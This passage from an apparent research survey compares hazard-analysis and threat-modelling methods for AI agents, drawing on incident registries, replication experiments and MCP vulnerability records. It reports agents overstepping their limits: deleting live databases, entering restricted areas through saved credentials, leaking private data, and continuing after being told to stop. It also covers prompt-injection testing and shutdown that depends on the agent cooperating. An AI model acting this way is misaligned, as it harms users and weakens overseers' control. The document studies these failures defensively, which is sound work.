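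### Two older methods

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a system's components, lists the ways each could fail and traces the effects. Analysts often rank the results with a risk priority number,

$$\text{RPN} = \text{severity} \times \text{occurrence} \times \text{difficulty of detection}$$

with each factor scored from 1 to 10. For agents, the occurrence score would mostly be guesswork, since nobody knows how often they fail.

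A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each step of a process. If the step is "delete inactive customers", the word "more" prompts the analyst to consider whether active customers could be deleted too.

Carlucci and colleagues considered both methods for an AI coding agent and chose neither. They objected that FMEA concentrates on individual components and can miss dangers that arise between them, and that HAZOP assumes a process with well-defined steps, each with a clear purpose. The objection to HAZOP seems fair for an agent that plans its own work, because there is no fixed list of steps to apply the guide words to. It is weaker for an assistant with five standard tasks, where HAZOP might be quicker than STPA and find many of the same problems.

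### What STPA has produced for AI agents

Doshi and colleagues applied a version of STPA to the calendar agent that revealed its user's clinic appointment. They listed everyone affected by the agent, asked what each person valued, and used the answers to define losses. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at a meeting value prompt notice, so another loss is a late update. They therefore required notification emails to contain only essential details and the agent to tell every attendee promptly about a change.

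Doshi and colleagues then turned the requirements into rules that software outside the model could enforce. After each change to an event, the agent must send one email to every attendee, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. They built a formal model of the agent and searched all its possible sequences of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still allowed ordinary rescheduling.

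This is a strong result for a narrow agent, provided that every piece of data carries the right privacy label. It is weaker evidence that STPA would have revealed the danger, because Doshi and colleagues used the clinic appointment as their motivating example and already knew which leak to look for.

Carlucci and colleagues analyzed a larger system, a coding agent inside a company that develops advanced AI. They based the company on public documents and did not model any particular one. Their control structure has three controllers (a safety team, a software engineer and the agent) and seven control actions. From these they derived 22 unsafe control actions and about 250 causal scenarios, which they grouped into 35 types. The types include a permission change that has no effect because the agent still holds an old credential, and a shutdown command that works only if the agent cooperates.

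One of the 22 unsafe actions is that the safety team shuts the agent down too late. The public documents give a delay of around 30 minutes before a person reviews a suspicious session. The PocketOS deletion took about nine seconds, according to Wang, Xiao and colleagues. The review delay is about 200 times as long, so the company would need a safeguard that acts before the deletion. A taxonomy entry such as "insufficient human oversight" would cover the problem, but it could also lead the company to hire more reviewers, who would still be too late to prevent the deletion.

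STPA is weaker on slow deterioration because it concentrates on particular commands. Carlucci and colleagues therefore used a second method to look for harm from normal variation in how people and systems work. This produced four patterns, including one in which a reviewer reads the agent's explanation alongside its code and confirms what the agent meant to do without checking the code independently. In another, a company upgrades the model overnight but leaves its monitoring set up for the old one.

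Other applications are more limited. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* examined how a research agent might leak an AI company's code, and identified both technical causes and organisational ones, such as commercial pressure. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, wrote a set of prompts to help analysts think of AI-specific causes, and tried them on an imagined intelligence agency that uses agents to monitor chats. They say their work does not yet fully address systems with several agents or with no single controller. This gap is significant because many companies now run agents in teams.

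### The no-attacker failures on record

The table below helps estimate how much of the recorded harm is of the kind that STPA should catch. Kumar and colleagues sort their 336 main records (generative AI, with the agent acting) by how each event came to light and how independently the agent was working. Each cell gives the number of records with realised harm out of all records in that group.

| How the event came to light | Assistant | Needs approval | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous | Total |
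|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-attacker failure | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 | 34 of 38 |
| In the wild (attack or attempt) | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 | 44 of 56 |
| Responsible disclosure | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 164 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 78 |

The totals column adds up to 81 records with realised harm. No-attacker failures account for 34 of them:

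$$\frac{4 + 1 + 16 + 13}{81} = \frac{34}{81} \approx 42\%$$

Failures with no attacker make up only 38 of the 336 records, or 11%, but a much larger share of the harm. Someone who judged the danger by the number of records would therefore give them too little attention.

Kumar and colleagues warn that none of their counts are failure rates. The 42% is a share of the harm that became public, so it doesn't measure the chance that an agent's next harmful act will be unprompted.

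The full registry's 92 no-attacker failures include two groups that the main results leave out:

| Group | No-attacker records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, and the agent acted | 38 | 34 |
| Physical autonomous systems without generative AI | 44 | 43 |
| The agent did not take the harmful action itself | 10 | 10 |
| Full registry | 92 | 87 |

We can learn little about what a language model will do with a database password from the failures of a machine that misjudges its surroundings, even though those failures can hurt people. So 38 is the better figure for AI agents as defined here.

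The share of harmful incidents without an attacker was much higher in a second collection. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected reports of incidents in which an agent acted through a tool. Of the 72 they studied that had caused real-world harm, 62 (86%) had no attacker. That figure may be too high, because they favoured incidents with detailed sources, and a company whose own agent deletes its data may be more willing to publish a full account than one that has been attacked. The share for all agents could be between 42% and 86% or outside that range. Still, a taxonomy that lists only attacks would miss a large share of the incidents in either collection.

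### Tests that always include an attacker

InjecAgent misses these failures because all its test cases contain an attacker's instruction. It also leaves out most kinds of system. Kumar and colleagues matched its 1,054 cases to the twelve kinds of system, or surfaces, in their registry. Office assistants and browser agents had 434 cases each, and coding agents had 186. The other nine surfaces, including MCP servers, memory stores and multi-agent systems, had none.

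The count of three surfaces out of twelve depends on how one matches cases to surfaces. InjecAgent runs on a single generic framework, and Kumar and colleagues assigned its cases to surfaces by the tools each case involves. Every case involves an attacker, however the cases are matched.

To fill the gap, testers would have to vary the agent's workload, its permissions, the state of the system and the means of recovery, without any hostile text. They could give the office assistant's live database a misleading name, or interrupt a backup, and then ask for a routine tidy-up. Some researchers already test agents this way. Kaya and colleagues' tasks include a request for a simple count during a code freeze and an order to free up disk space quickly. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) lists failures such as poor planning and skipped or misordered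 steps, which overlap with STPA's unsafe control actions.

Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents as tests. AI agents read each report, identified the cause given in it, and built an offline copy of the situation and a control that was identical except that it lacked that cause. In one replication, based on the breach of an Australian Medicare portal, the agent being tested had a browser with a saved sign-in to a restricted area. Agents built on five current models entered the area in 14 of 15 sessions and in none of the 30 control sessions.

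Across all 108 replications, the five models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. Every model did more harm in the replications with no attacker than in those of prompt injection. Current models may have had more training against prompt injection, or the no-attacker situations may have been harder to recognise. Either way, a company that tested only for injected instructions would have missed the situations in which these models did the most harm.

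The replications also show that a warning works better when it describes the specific hazard. Wang, Alam and colleagues added a warning after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence, for instance that running the tests would delete the live database. Harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm between 83% and 98%, and repeating a general rule did little better. However, somebody has to know the hazard in advance to write the specific warning, and the purpose of a hazard analysis is to find it.

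### How 695 failures looked to the people involved

In November 2026, Wang, Xiao and colleagues published a taxonomy that focuses on what people could see, stop or undo when an agent failed. They built it from incidents instead of working back from losses, but many of its categories correspond to parts of STPA's control loop.

They searched all 3,754 records in the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database as of 17 June 2026 for the names of 98 agent products, the "agentic" tag, or the words "agent" or "bot" in titles, and found 979 records. They removed 29 duplicates and then 255 records that didn't involve a deployed agent, had caused no actual failure or harm, or had nothing to do with interaction between people and the agent, which left 695.

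Two authors developed the categories from 200 of these incidents, revising them more than sixteen times. An incident can belong to several categories. They also recorded whether the user was involved at each step (low autonomy, 453 incidents) or the agent took the lead (high autonomy, 242 incidents).

| Failure | Plain definition | All | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 38% | 38% | 38% |
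| Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 32% | 41% | 17% |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects something else | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Unclear agent role | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Insufficient control | The user can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 12% | 10% | 15% |
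| No timely intervention | The problem is visible, but there is no time to stop it | 9% | 1% | 22% |
| Behavioural drift | The agent gradually departs from its role or the user's wishes | 8% | 9% | 5% |
| Unhealthy dependency | Users come to rely on the agent for support or judgement | 8% | 11% | 2% |
| Overextended authority | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 6% | 4% | 12% |
| Failed intervention or handoff | Someone tries to stop the agent or take over, and it doesn't work | 6% | 6% | 7% |
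| No effective repair | People can't undo the harm or put it right | 6% | 5% | 8% |
| Limited visibility | The user can't see what the agent is doing or about to do | 5% | 4% | 8% |

In STPA's terms, "limited visibility" is missing feedback, and "no timely intervention" is a stop command that comes too late. Encouragingly, people who started from incidents arrived at questions similar to those safety engineers ask, though the match doesn't satisfy the date rule.

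The most striking difference is in "no timely intervention", which rises from 1% at low autonomy to 22% at high autonomy. Wang, Xiao and colleagues draw no conclusion from such differences, because the data reflect what became public. Their definitions probably also explain part of this difference. They classed an incident as high autonomy when the agent worked without the user's involvement at each step, which gives the user less chance to step in.

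The 695 incidents include attacks as well as failures with no attacker. In one, somebody broke into a trading agent's dashboard and had it transfer about $106,000 in cryptocurrency. The collection also covers systems that aren't agents in the sense used here, including companion chatbots, voice assistants and a Tesla on Autopilot that was in a fatal crash. Much of the large share for unclear provenance comes from systems that only produced text.

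The researchers checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over, and 23 qualified. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents in the two databases, equal to a third of the number they analysed. All 23 fitted an existing category, which suggests that the list of categories is fairly complete for incidents of this kind, though the percentages are less certain.

The two databases also have surprisingly little in common. Among incidents with "agent" in the title, Wang, Xiao and colleagues compared 20 from AIAAIC with 16 from the AI Incident Database and found six in both. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct ones:

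$$J = \frac{6}{20 + 16 - 6} = 20\%$$

A researcher who used either database alone would have missed at least a third of the 30 incidents. The sample is small, and the databases overlap more in it than the 29 duplicates among the 979 records would imply. If a fifth of the distinct incidents had been in both databases, there would have been about 163 duplicates. Either the databases overlap much less outside the sample, or some incidents are still in the collection twice under different titles.

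### Expert time and the analyst's judgement

The first objection to STPA is the amount of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with five components and 20 control actions. With four forms of unsafe action for each, and four scenarios for each of those, the analyst could have

$$20 \times 4 = 80 \text{ unsafe control actions and } 80 \times 4 = 320 \text{ scenarios}$$

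Reviewing the scenarios alone would take more than 50 hours at ten minutes each, and a company that adds a new tool every week would have to revisit them repeatedly.

Companies can reduce the work by starting with one loss. An analysis of the office assistant's "delete records" command would have about 16 scenarios. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks, and cites a pilot study at Google. In the pilot, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The pilot concerned the reliability of online services, and the claim about prevented incidents is a judgement about what would have happened, but it suggests that a large company could manage the work.

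Language models can also do some of the hazard analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found them effective at going through the checklist of unsafe actions, and Carlucci and colleagues used one to draft their 250 scenarios. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI-assisted hazard-analysis tool and found, among other dangers, that someone could tamper with the description of a system to steer the results.

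A more serious objection is that the results depend on the analyst. If nobody at the company thinks of an employee's privacy as something to protect, the analysis will miss the email about the clinic appointment. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which are meant to make each judgement visible so that others can challenge it.

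Their analysis illustrates both points. In their table of unsafe control actions, the column for commands that last too long or end too soon is blank for all seven control actions. An agent that keeps running shell commands after its user tells it to stop is an obvious candidate for that column, and the email deletion was a similar failure. They describe their results as exploratory. Because the method requires the column, a reader can find the blank within minutes, whereas a gap in an ordinary list of threats would be much harder to notice.

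### Scenarios without frequencies

STPA doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately did not rank their 16 scenarios, because estimates based on public information would have looked more precise than they were. A company with time to test only a few of them therefore has no likelihoods to guide its choice, but it can start with the worst losses and the easiest tests.

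Experiments can supply part of the missing information. Wang, Alam and colleagues measure the effect of a hazard $H$ on a model as the difference between two probabilities of harm, one with the hazard deliberately present and one with it removed:

$$\tau = \Pr(\text{harm} \mid H \text{ present}) - \Pr(\text{harm} \mid H \text{ removed})$$

In the Medicare replication, this difference was 14/15 − 0/30, or about 0.93. A company could test an STPA scenario the same way by building a test database with a misleading label and a copy with a correct one, then running the assistant on both. If the assistant deletes live records in eight out of 20 runs with the misleading label and in none with the correct one, the scenario deserves attention. To estimate how often the harm would happen in practice, the company would also need to know how often its labels are wrong, which it can learn from its own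 systems but not from public incident records.

No published study appears to have tested an STPA of an AI agent against that agent's later incidents. Applying STPA to agents has produced detailed, plausible scenarios, and incident counts show that failures without an attacker do a lot of harm, but neither establishes that an analyst using STPA would have found the failures that later occurred.

Such a test would be possible now. The coding-agent analysis by Carlucci and colleagues dates from June 2026 and lists its hazards, unsafe actions and scenario types in full. Researchers could take the internal incidents that AI companies report after that date and ask people who haven't seen the outcomes what the list would have led them to check. The company in the analysis is a composite, so some misses would come from the model of the company rather than from STPA. A developer could run a fairer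 test by analysing its own agent, sealing the results and opening them a year later.

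## Experiments on how much each method finds

There is more evidence on ordinary software, where researchers have measured for well over a decade how well people identify threats. In a typical experiment, students or engineers study the design of a system and list its threats. Experts then compare their work with a reference list and calculate two ratios:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct threats reported}}{\text{all threats reported}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct threats reported}}{\text{all threats on the reference list}}$$

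If a team reports ten threats for a system with 40 on its reference list, and eight of the ten are correct, its precision is 80% and its recall is 20%. High precision means a company wastes little time on false alarms. Recall matters more for anticipating incidents, because people seldom test for threats they haven't listed.

### Student teams and a newspaper system

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen tested STRIDE with 57 master's students over three years of a university course. In the first two years, ten teams analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers. It had no logins, activity logs or encryption, so there were many threats to find. After three lectures, each team had a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home. The students used STRIDE's catalogue of 12 threat trees, which break each kind of threat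 into more specific ones. In the third year, four more teams added logins and access rules to the system before analysing it.

| Average per team | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Elements in the diagram | 14.3 | 47.25 |
| Person-hours spent | 25.1 | 73.75 |
| Precision | 81% | 76% |
| Recall | 36% | 31% |
| Correct threats per hour, without writing up | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Recall varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. The median recall in the first two years was about 26%, and excluding the best team lowers the average from 36% to 29%. The best team's precision was 78%, close to the average, so its high recall didn't come from guessing.

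Scandariato and colleagues found no link between the hours a team spent and the number of correct threats it reported. Teams did worst on denial of service, where they missed almost three times as many threats as they found. They did not consistently miss the same ones. The researchers suspected that the size of the catalogue had overwhelmed the teams, since it leads to 20 specific threats for denial of service alone.

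The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more, so a company has reason to be cautious if its analysts report that the job was easy.

STRIDE may still have improved the students' thinking. The third-year teams wrote security requirements for logins and access before and after the analysis. Before it, every team assumed that some kind of login existed, and none of their access rules covered deleting information, although deletion mattered for the newspaper system. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, session time limits and monitoring of suspicious login attempts. The study had no comparison group, so the second attempt might have been more thorough even without STRIDE.

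### What the 36% is a share of

The reference list came from STRIDE's own threat catalogue. Two of the researchers decided which catalogue threats applied to the newspaper system. They counted a reported threat as correct only if it matched a catalogue entry, applied under the stated assumptions and had a realistic description. A team that reported a real danger outside the catalogue would have lost precision and gained no recall. The 36% therefore measures how much of this list the students found, and a team with perfect recall could still have missed threats outside it.

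The result also depends on the counting rule. STRIDE allows analysts to report a threat once for all similar elements, so a single entry for eavesdropping can cover every connection. Scandariato and colleagues counted missed threats the same way, which gave about 60 threats per team. If they had counted each element separately, the average list would have had 214 threats, and the 21 correct ones in an average report would have been about 10% of it. That would have been unfair to teams that followed the instructions, but it shows that a recall figure means little without a description of the list used to calculate it.

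### Single parts or pairs of parts

An experiment with 110 master's students in 27 teams compared two versions of STRIDE, one applied to each component separately and the other to the interactions between components. The teams analyzed a home monitoring system made up of sensors, a gateway and a cloud service. One might expect the interaction version to find more of the flaws that arise between components. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students, who mostly worked in pairs and had about half as much time.

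| Average per team | Original, by part | Original, by interaction | Replication, by part | Replication, by interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 40% | 43% |
| Recall | 62% | 49% | not measured | not measured |

In the original experiment, teams that analyzed the parts separately had higher recall, and a difference that large would seldom occur by chance. The other differences between the two versions could easily have been due to chance. The interaction version has a more complicated reference chart, which may have put beginners who used it at a disadvantage, so the result doesn't show which version would suit an experienced analyst.

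The interaction teams were slightly ahead in the replication, largely because one of them found 10.8 correct threats an hour. The other nine averaged 2.8, close to the 2.5 for the teams that took the parts separately. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two versions were equivalent, meaning that they differed by less than half a threat per hour and less than five percentage points of precision. The tests didn't establish equivalence on either measure. The replication gives no reason to prefer either version, but it doesn't show that they work equally well.

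Precision for the part-by-part version was 81% in the newspaper study, 60% in the original comparison and 40% in the replication. The studies used different systems, time limits and marking rules, all of which affect the score. In the replication, for example, a threat counted as wrong if it lacked a description or a stated assumption, even though the task made assumptions optional. Only 7 of one team's 70 threats counted as correct. None of these figures is therefore a reliable estimate of the precision a company's own analysts would achieve.

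Each team in the original experiment drew its own diagram, so the researchers needed a separate reference list for every team. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (Tuma and Mbaka, 2022) proposes a further replication in which everyone works from the same diagram. This would make the scores easier to compare. It would also remove a source of error that matters in practice, because analysts given a finished diagram can't forget to draw a component.

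### Two teams at an automotive company

Far fewer professional analysts have taken part. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) observed seven people at an automotive company analysing a mobile app for updating vehicle software. A team of three used STRIDE and rated the importance of each threat after finding it. A team of four, including a trainee, used a variant called eSTRIDE, in which the team first marks the most valuable data on the diagram and then looks only for threats to that data's most important security needs. Each team had six hours over two days.

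| Threats reported | STRIDE team | eSTRIDE team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, high priority | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Correct, medium priority | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, low priority | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| All correct threats | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| Too vague to judge | 15 | 0 | – |

Neither team reported a threat that was definitely wrong, so both had a precision of 100%. But this calculation leaves out the 15 of the STRIDE team's 27 entries that did not describe a realistic attack or a weakness. Counting those entries as wrong would lower the team's precision to 44%.

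One of the vague entries read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." Someone could easily file a theft of credentials under it afterwards, but a tester who read it beforehand would not know what to check. The eSTRIDE team's entry for the same threat named the data an attacker could collect and what the attacker could reach with it. Most of the vague entries concerned unimportant threats. The eSTRIDE team had discussed eight of the 15 and decided the attacks weren't feasible, and it had skipped six others under its rules.

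### What the small overlap implies

The two teams found 19 different correct threats between them, but only six appeared in both reports. Each team missed about a third of these threats, and there may be others that neither team found.

Biologists have a way to estimate how many. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ as the sizes of the two batches and $m$ as the number in both, the estimated total is

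$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 13}{6} = 26$$

On this estimate, the app had about 26 threats, including seven that neither team found. Each team's recall was about 50%, which is higher than the average in the newspaper study but still low for experienced people who know the product.

The estimate is very rough. It would have been 39 with four threats in common and about 20 with eight. The formula also assumes that the two teams find threats independently. Some threats are easier to find than others, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The eSTRIDE rules have the opposite effect, because they made the eSTRIDE team skip minor threats that the STRIDE team looked for.

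For high-priority threats alone, the formula gives 4 × 8 / 4 = 8, the number the eSTRIDE team found. This is encouraging, but the formula can't count threats that neither method leads people to consider. Both teams used STRIDE's six categories, so an update that damages a vehicle without any attacker could be missing from both lists.

Adding a second team's threats lengthened either team's list by about half. Since Scandariato and colleagues found no benefit from longer hours, a company with six analysts might do better to split them into two teams that work separately and then merge their results. The company could also use the overlap between the two lists to estimate how many threats both teams had missed, which it couldn't do with a single list.

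The comparison between the methods is less reliable than the finding about overlap. Some of the researchers had developed eSTRIDE, and one of them judged the results, which colleagues at the company then checked. The STRIDE team also had one fewer member and finished about an hour early.

A longer version of *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, added a second company whose employees were newer to security, bringing the total to 15 participants. The two methods again found threats at similar rates, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones. Security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results. Each company had only two teams, so the differences could still have come from the people rather than the methods.

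### Attack trees, diagrams and tables

Other experiments compare methods of identifying attacks without a fixed checklist, such as attack trees and misuse cases. An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal, such as obtaining the payroll file, and branches into the ways of achieving it. A misuse case starts with something the system is supposed to do, such as forwarding an email, and describes how somebody could abuse it.

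Opdahl and Sindre compared the two methods with 63 students. According to Scandariato and colleagues, attack trees seemed to produce more threats, but Opdahl and Sindre did not assess whether the threats were correct or relevant. This is a serious gap because a method that encourages long lists will do well in such a comparison even if many entries are useless. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, cite a later study of practitioners by Karpati and colleagues, in which attack trees again produced more threats, but the difference was not statistically significant.

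Labunets and colleagues compared CORAS, a method that represents risks in diagrams, with SREP, which uses text, and found that people identified threats more effectively with the diagrams. But in a replication with students, Mbaka and Tuma found that the two methods were statistically equivalent in the quality of the threats and safeguards people identified. Equivalence is a stronger finding than the absence of a significant difference, because it means the data could rule out a large gap. In a further study from 2017, Labunets and colleagues found that tables and diagrams were equivalent for assessing security risks.

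If the format of an analysis makes so little difference, redrawing a risk taxonomy as a diagram is unlikely to help people find more risks, and regrouping its entries may not help much either. Scandariato and colleagues describe an experiment in which Meland and colleagues gave seven professionals one of two libraries of ready-made threats. One contained complete misuse-case diagrams, and the other contained short fragments sorted by STRIDE category. The professionals found similar numbers and types of threats with both. Seven people are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but the result is consistent with the other results.

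In similar experiments in safety engineering, Jung and colleagues compared ordinary fault trees, which work back from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it, with a version that builds the tree from the system's components. The participants were seven doctoral candidates and then 11 practitioners, and Mbaka and Tuma report no major difference in the quality of the results. Both methods work back from a failure, so the comparison can't show whether hazard-based methods find more than lists of attacks.

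### Checking threats with a language model

Language models can now write a long list of threats in minutes, as they did for the 193 threats that Nguyen and colleagues used to score security frameworks. Someone still has to decide which threats are real, and a 2024 study by Mbaka and Tuma includes a pilot test of whether a language model helps with that decision.

In one experiment, 41 students received descriptions of two common software development tasks: updating a code repository on GitHub and deploying a program on Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. Each description came with five real threats and five false ones, and the students had to choose the real ones. One group received no further help. The other three had a data-flow diagram, advice from the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo, or both.

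| Help provided | Real threats accepted (of 10) | False threats accepted (of 10) | Precision, from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 70% |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 63% |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 67% |
| Diagram and language model | 8.1 | 7.4 | 52% |

A student who accepted all 20 threats would have had a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%. The group with both kinds of help came close to accepting everything, with 81% of the real threats and 74% of the false ones accepted. The group with only the language model had the highest recall, but it also accepted more false threats than the students who worked without help.

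All 21 students who used the model accepted its first answer. Only two of them had any practical experience in security, and the other 19 had at most attended some lectures. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is also far behind current models, which would probably give better advice. But if people always accept the first answer, the result is only as reliable as the model.

It is more surprising that the diagram didn't help, since architecture-based methods depend so much on one. In those methods, analysts use the diagram to ask questions about each part of the system. Here the threats were already written, so the diagram was useful only for checking them. It may matter much more when people have to come up with the threats themselves.

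One of the false threats shows how difficult it is to write a reference list. In it, an attacker with no account submits code to somebody else's GitHub repository. The researchers class the threat as false because GitHub lets owners set rules that protect parts of a repository from changes. They are probably right that it is false, since GitHub normally refuses changes from people without permission. But their explanation relies on a setting that the owner has to turn on, and a tester who reasoned this way would dismiss the threat without checking whether the owner had done so.

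### Expert lists and later faults

The controlled experiments that measured correctness all used experts' judgments of which threats were realistic. An expert can be right that an attack is possible even if nobody ever attempts it, so a precision of 81% does not mean that 81% of the threats a team identifies will happen. Similarly, a recall of 36% does not mean that the team anticipated 36% of the system's later failures.

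To connect the two, let $c$ be the share of later faults that are on the experts' list and $r$ the share of those that the analysts find. Let $s$ be the share of the other faults that the analysts find even though the experts did not list them. Then

$$\text{share of later faults found} = c\,r + (1-c)\,s$$

If we assume that the faults that later occur are about as easy to find as the rest of the list, the experiments provide a figure for $r$, but they don't provide one for $c$. The newspaper study's marking scheme treated anything that contributed to $s$ as a mistake.

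Suppose $r$ is 36% and the analysts find nothing outside the experts' list. They will have found 32% of the later faults if the list contains 90% of those faults, but only 18% if it contains half. The same classroom result could therefore mean that the analysts anticipated very different shares of the later faults.

For AI agents, $c$ could be low if the experts list only attacks, since 42% of the records with realised harm in the Agent Incident Registry's main results had no attacker. If future harmful incidents followed the same pattern, a list of every possible attack would cover only 58% of them, and analysts who found 36% of that list would anticipate about 21%. This is only an illustration, since it combines students' work on a newspaper system with an uneven sample of agent failures. But it shows that better training in STRIDE could raise $r$ without helping analysts find failures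 that STRIDE doesn't cover.

Only a few studies follow analysts after they finish. In 2018, Stevens and colleagues reported on introducing threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command. They taught 25 practitioners a method called Center of Gravity, which originated in nineteenth-century military strategy and starts from the most important risks. Tuma and colleagues report that the practitioners produced very accurate results and still considered threat modelling useful 30 and 120 days later.

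Unlike classroom experiments, this provides evidence that threat modelling can become part of people's work. But people may find a method useful because it helps them organise their work or explain to managers why a safeguard is worth the money, even if it didn't help them foresee the next intrusion. To measure foresight, researchers would have to keep the original lists of threats and compare them with the intrusions that followed, including those that came by routes nobody had listed.

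A faster way is to use a system whose later faults are already known and hide its history from the analysts. OpenClaw's code from the end of January 2026 would be suitable, because its maintainers later published hundreds of security advisories about it. Researchers could randomly assign people who had never worked on OpenClaw to use STRIDE, an OWASP list or STPA, and give each group the same number of hours. Judges who did not know which method a group had used would decide whether each problem the group listed would have led a tester to a fault found later. Those faults would have to include the ones in the advisories and failures without an attacker, such as accidental deletions.

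Such an experiment would compare all three approaches on the same system and against real faults. It would be harder to run with a language model as the analyst, because the training data of a model trained after January 2026 may include the advisories.

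## Disclosed vulnerabilities that are ordinary coding errors

Most vulnerabilities disclosed in MCP software are ordinary programming mistakes that were around long before AI agents, such as failing to check a file name or passing untrusted input to the operating system. These mistakes are hard to anticipate with a taxonomy used at the design stage, because the code that will contain them does not exist yet.

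### Twenty-four records

For *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched the CVE catalogue for records from January 2025 to February 2026 that matched "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol". They found 119 records, or 108 after removing duplicates and reserved or rejected entries. In 72 of those, "MCP" did not refer to the protocol. Another eight mentioned the protocol only in passing, and four were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24.

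Sixteen of the 24 vulnerabilities belong to three types. Seven are command injections, in which text from outside becomes part of a command to the operating system. Five are path traversals, in which a file path leads out of the folder the software is supposed to stay in. The other four are labeled remote code execution, which means an attacker can run code on someone else's machine. This type overlaps with command injection because it describes a result rather than a mistake, and command injection can lead to that result.

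He and colleagues attribute 18 of the 24 to poor input checking. These are the 16 above, a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in a web page, and a text-matching rule that an attacker can make run very slowly.

Eleven of the vulnerabilities are in MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to an agent. Eight are in clients, the AI applications that call those tools, and five are in the development kits that programmers use to build both. He et al. describe the server flaws as classic coding errors and suggest that client and kit flaws tend to involve areas such as logins and stored passwords. Their list doesn't support this contrast, because 8 of the 13 client and kit flaws are command injection or remote code execution.

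### A comparison that could overwrite a file

CVE-2025-68144 is a typical case. It affects mcp-server-git, Anthropic's official MCP server for git. Software developers use git to track versions of their code. An agent can ask the server to compare two versions, and the server used to pass the version name it received to git unchanged.

Git treats text that starts with a dash as a command option, and one option saves the result of a comparison to a file. Anyone who controlled the name given to a comparison could therefore make a harmless-looking comparison overwrite a file on the computer. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the fixed version rejects names that start with a dash and checks that the name refers to something in git's records.

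He et al. rate this flaw critical and describe an attack that runs arbitrary commands. The official record lists only file overwriting, and GitHub scored the flaw 6.3 out of 10 (medium). Intruder, a site that tracks vulnerabilities, also lists a score of 7.1 (high) on an older version of the scale. He et al. found that 21 of the 24 vulnerabilities were critical or high, but that figure is too high if they rated others the same way.

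### Twenty-four or ninety-nine

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives a much larger total of 99 CVEs for MCP-related software in 2025 alone. Only 17 of the 24 records have 2025 numbers, and one of those, NVD's *CVE-2025-68205 Detail* (2025), is unrelated to AI. It describes a copy-and-paste error in a Linux audio driver called nvhdmi-mcp. The other 16 are about a sixth of Microsoft's figure.

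The filters can't explain most of this gap. Even before He and colleagues removed the passing mentions and incomplete records, they had only 36 records that concerned the protocol. Two researchers reviewed 30 of the 84 records that the filters had excluded and found no mistakes. If those 30 were a random sample, the filters probably wrongly excluded no more than about six records.

Most of the difference must therefore come from the search itself or from what Microsoft counts as "MCP-related software", a term it doesn't define. A keyword search of CVE descriptions would miss a flaw in an application's MCP features if the description didn't mention MCP. The 24 also omit two well-known vulnerabilities that He and colleagues mention in their paper, one in MCP Inspector, a testing tool, and one in mcp-remote, a connection program. The audio driver stayed in the set because the review covered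 only excluded records.

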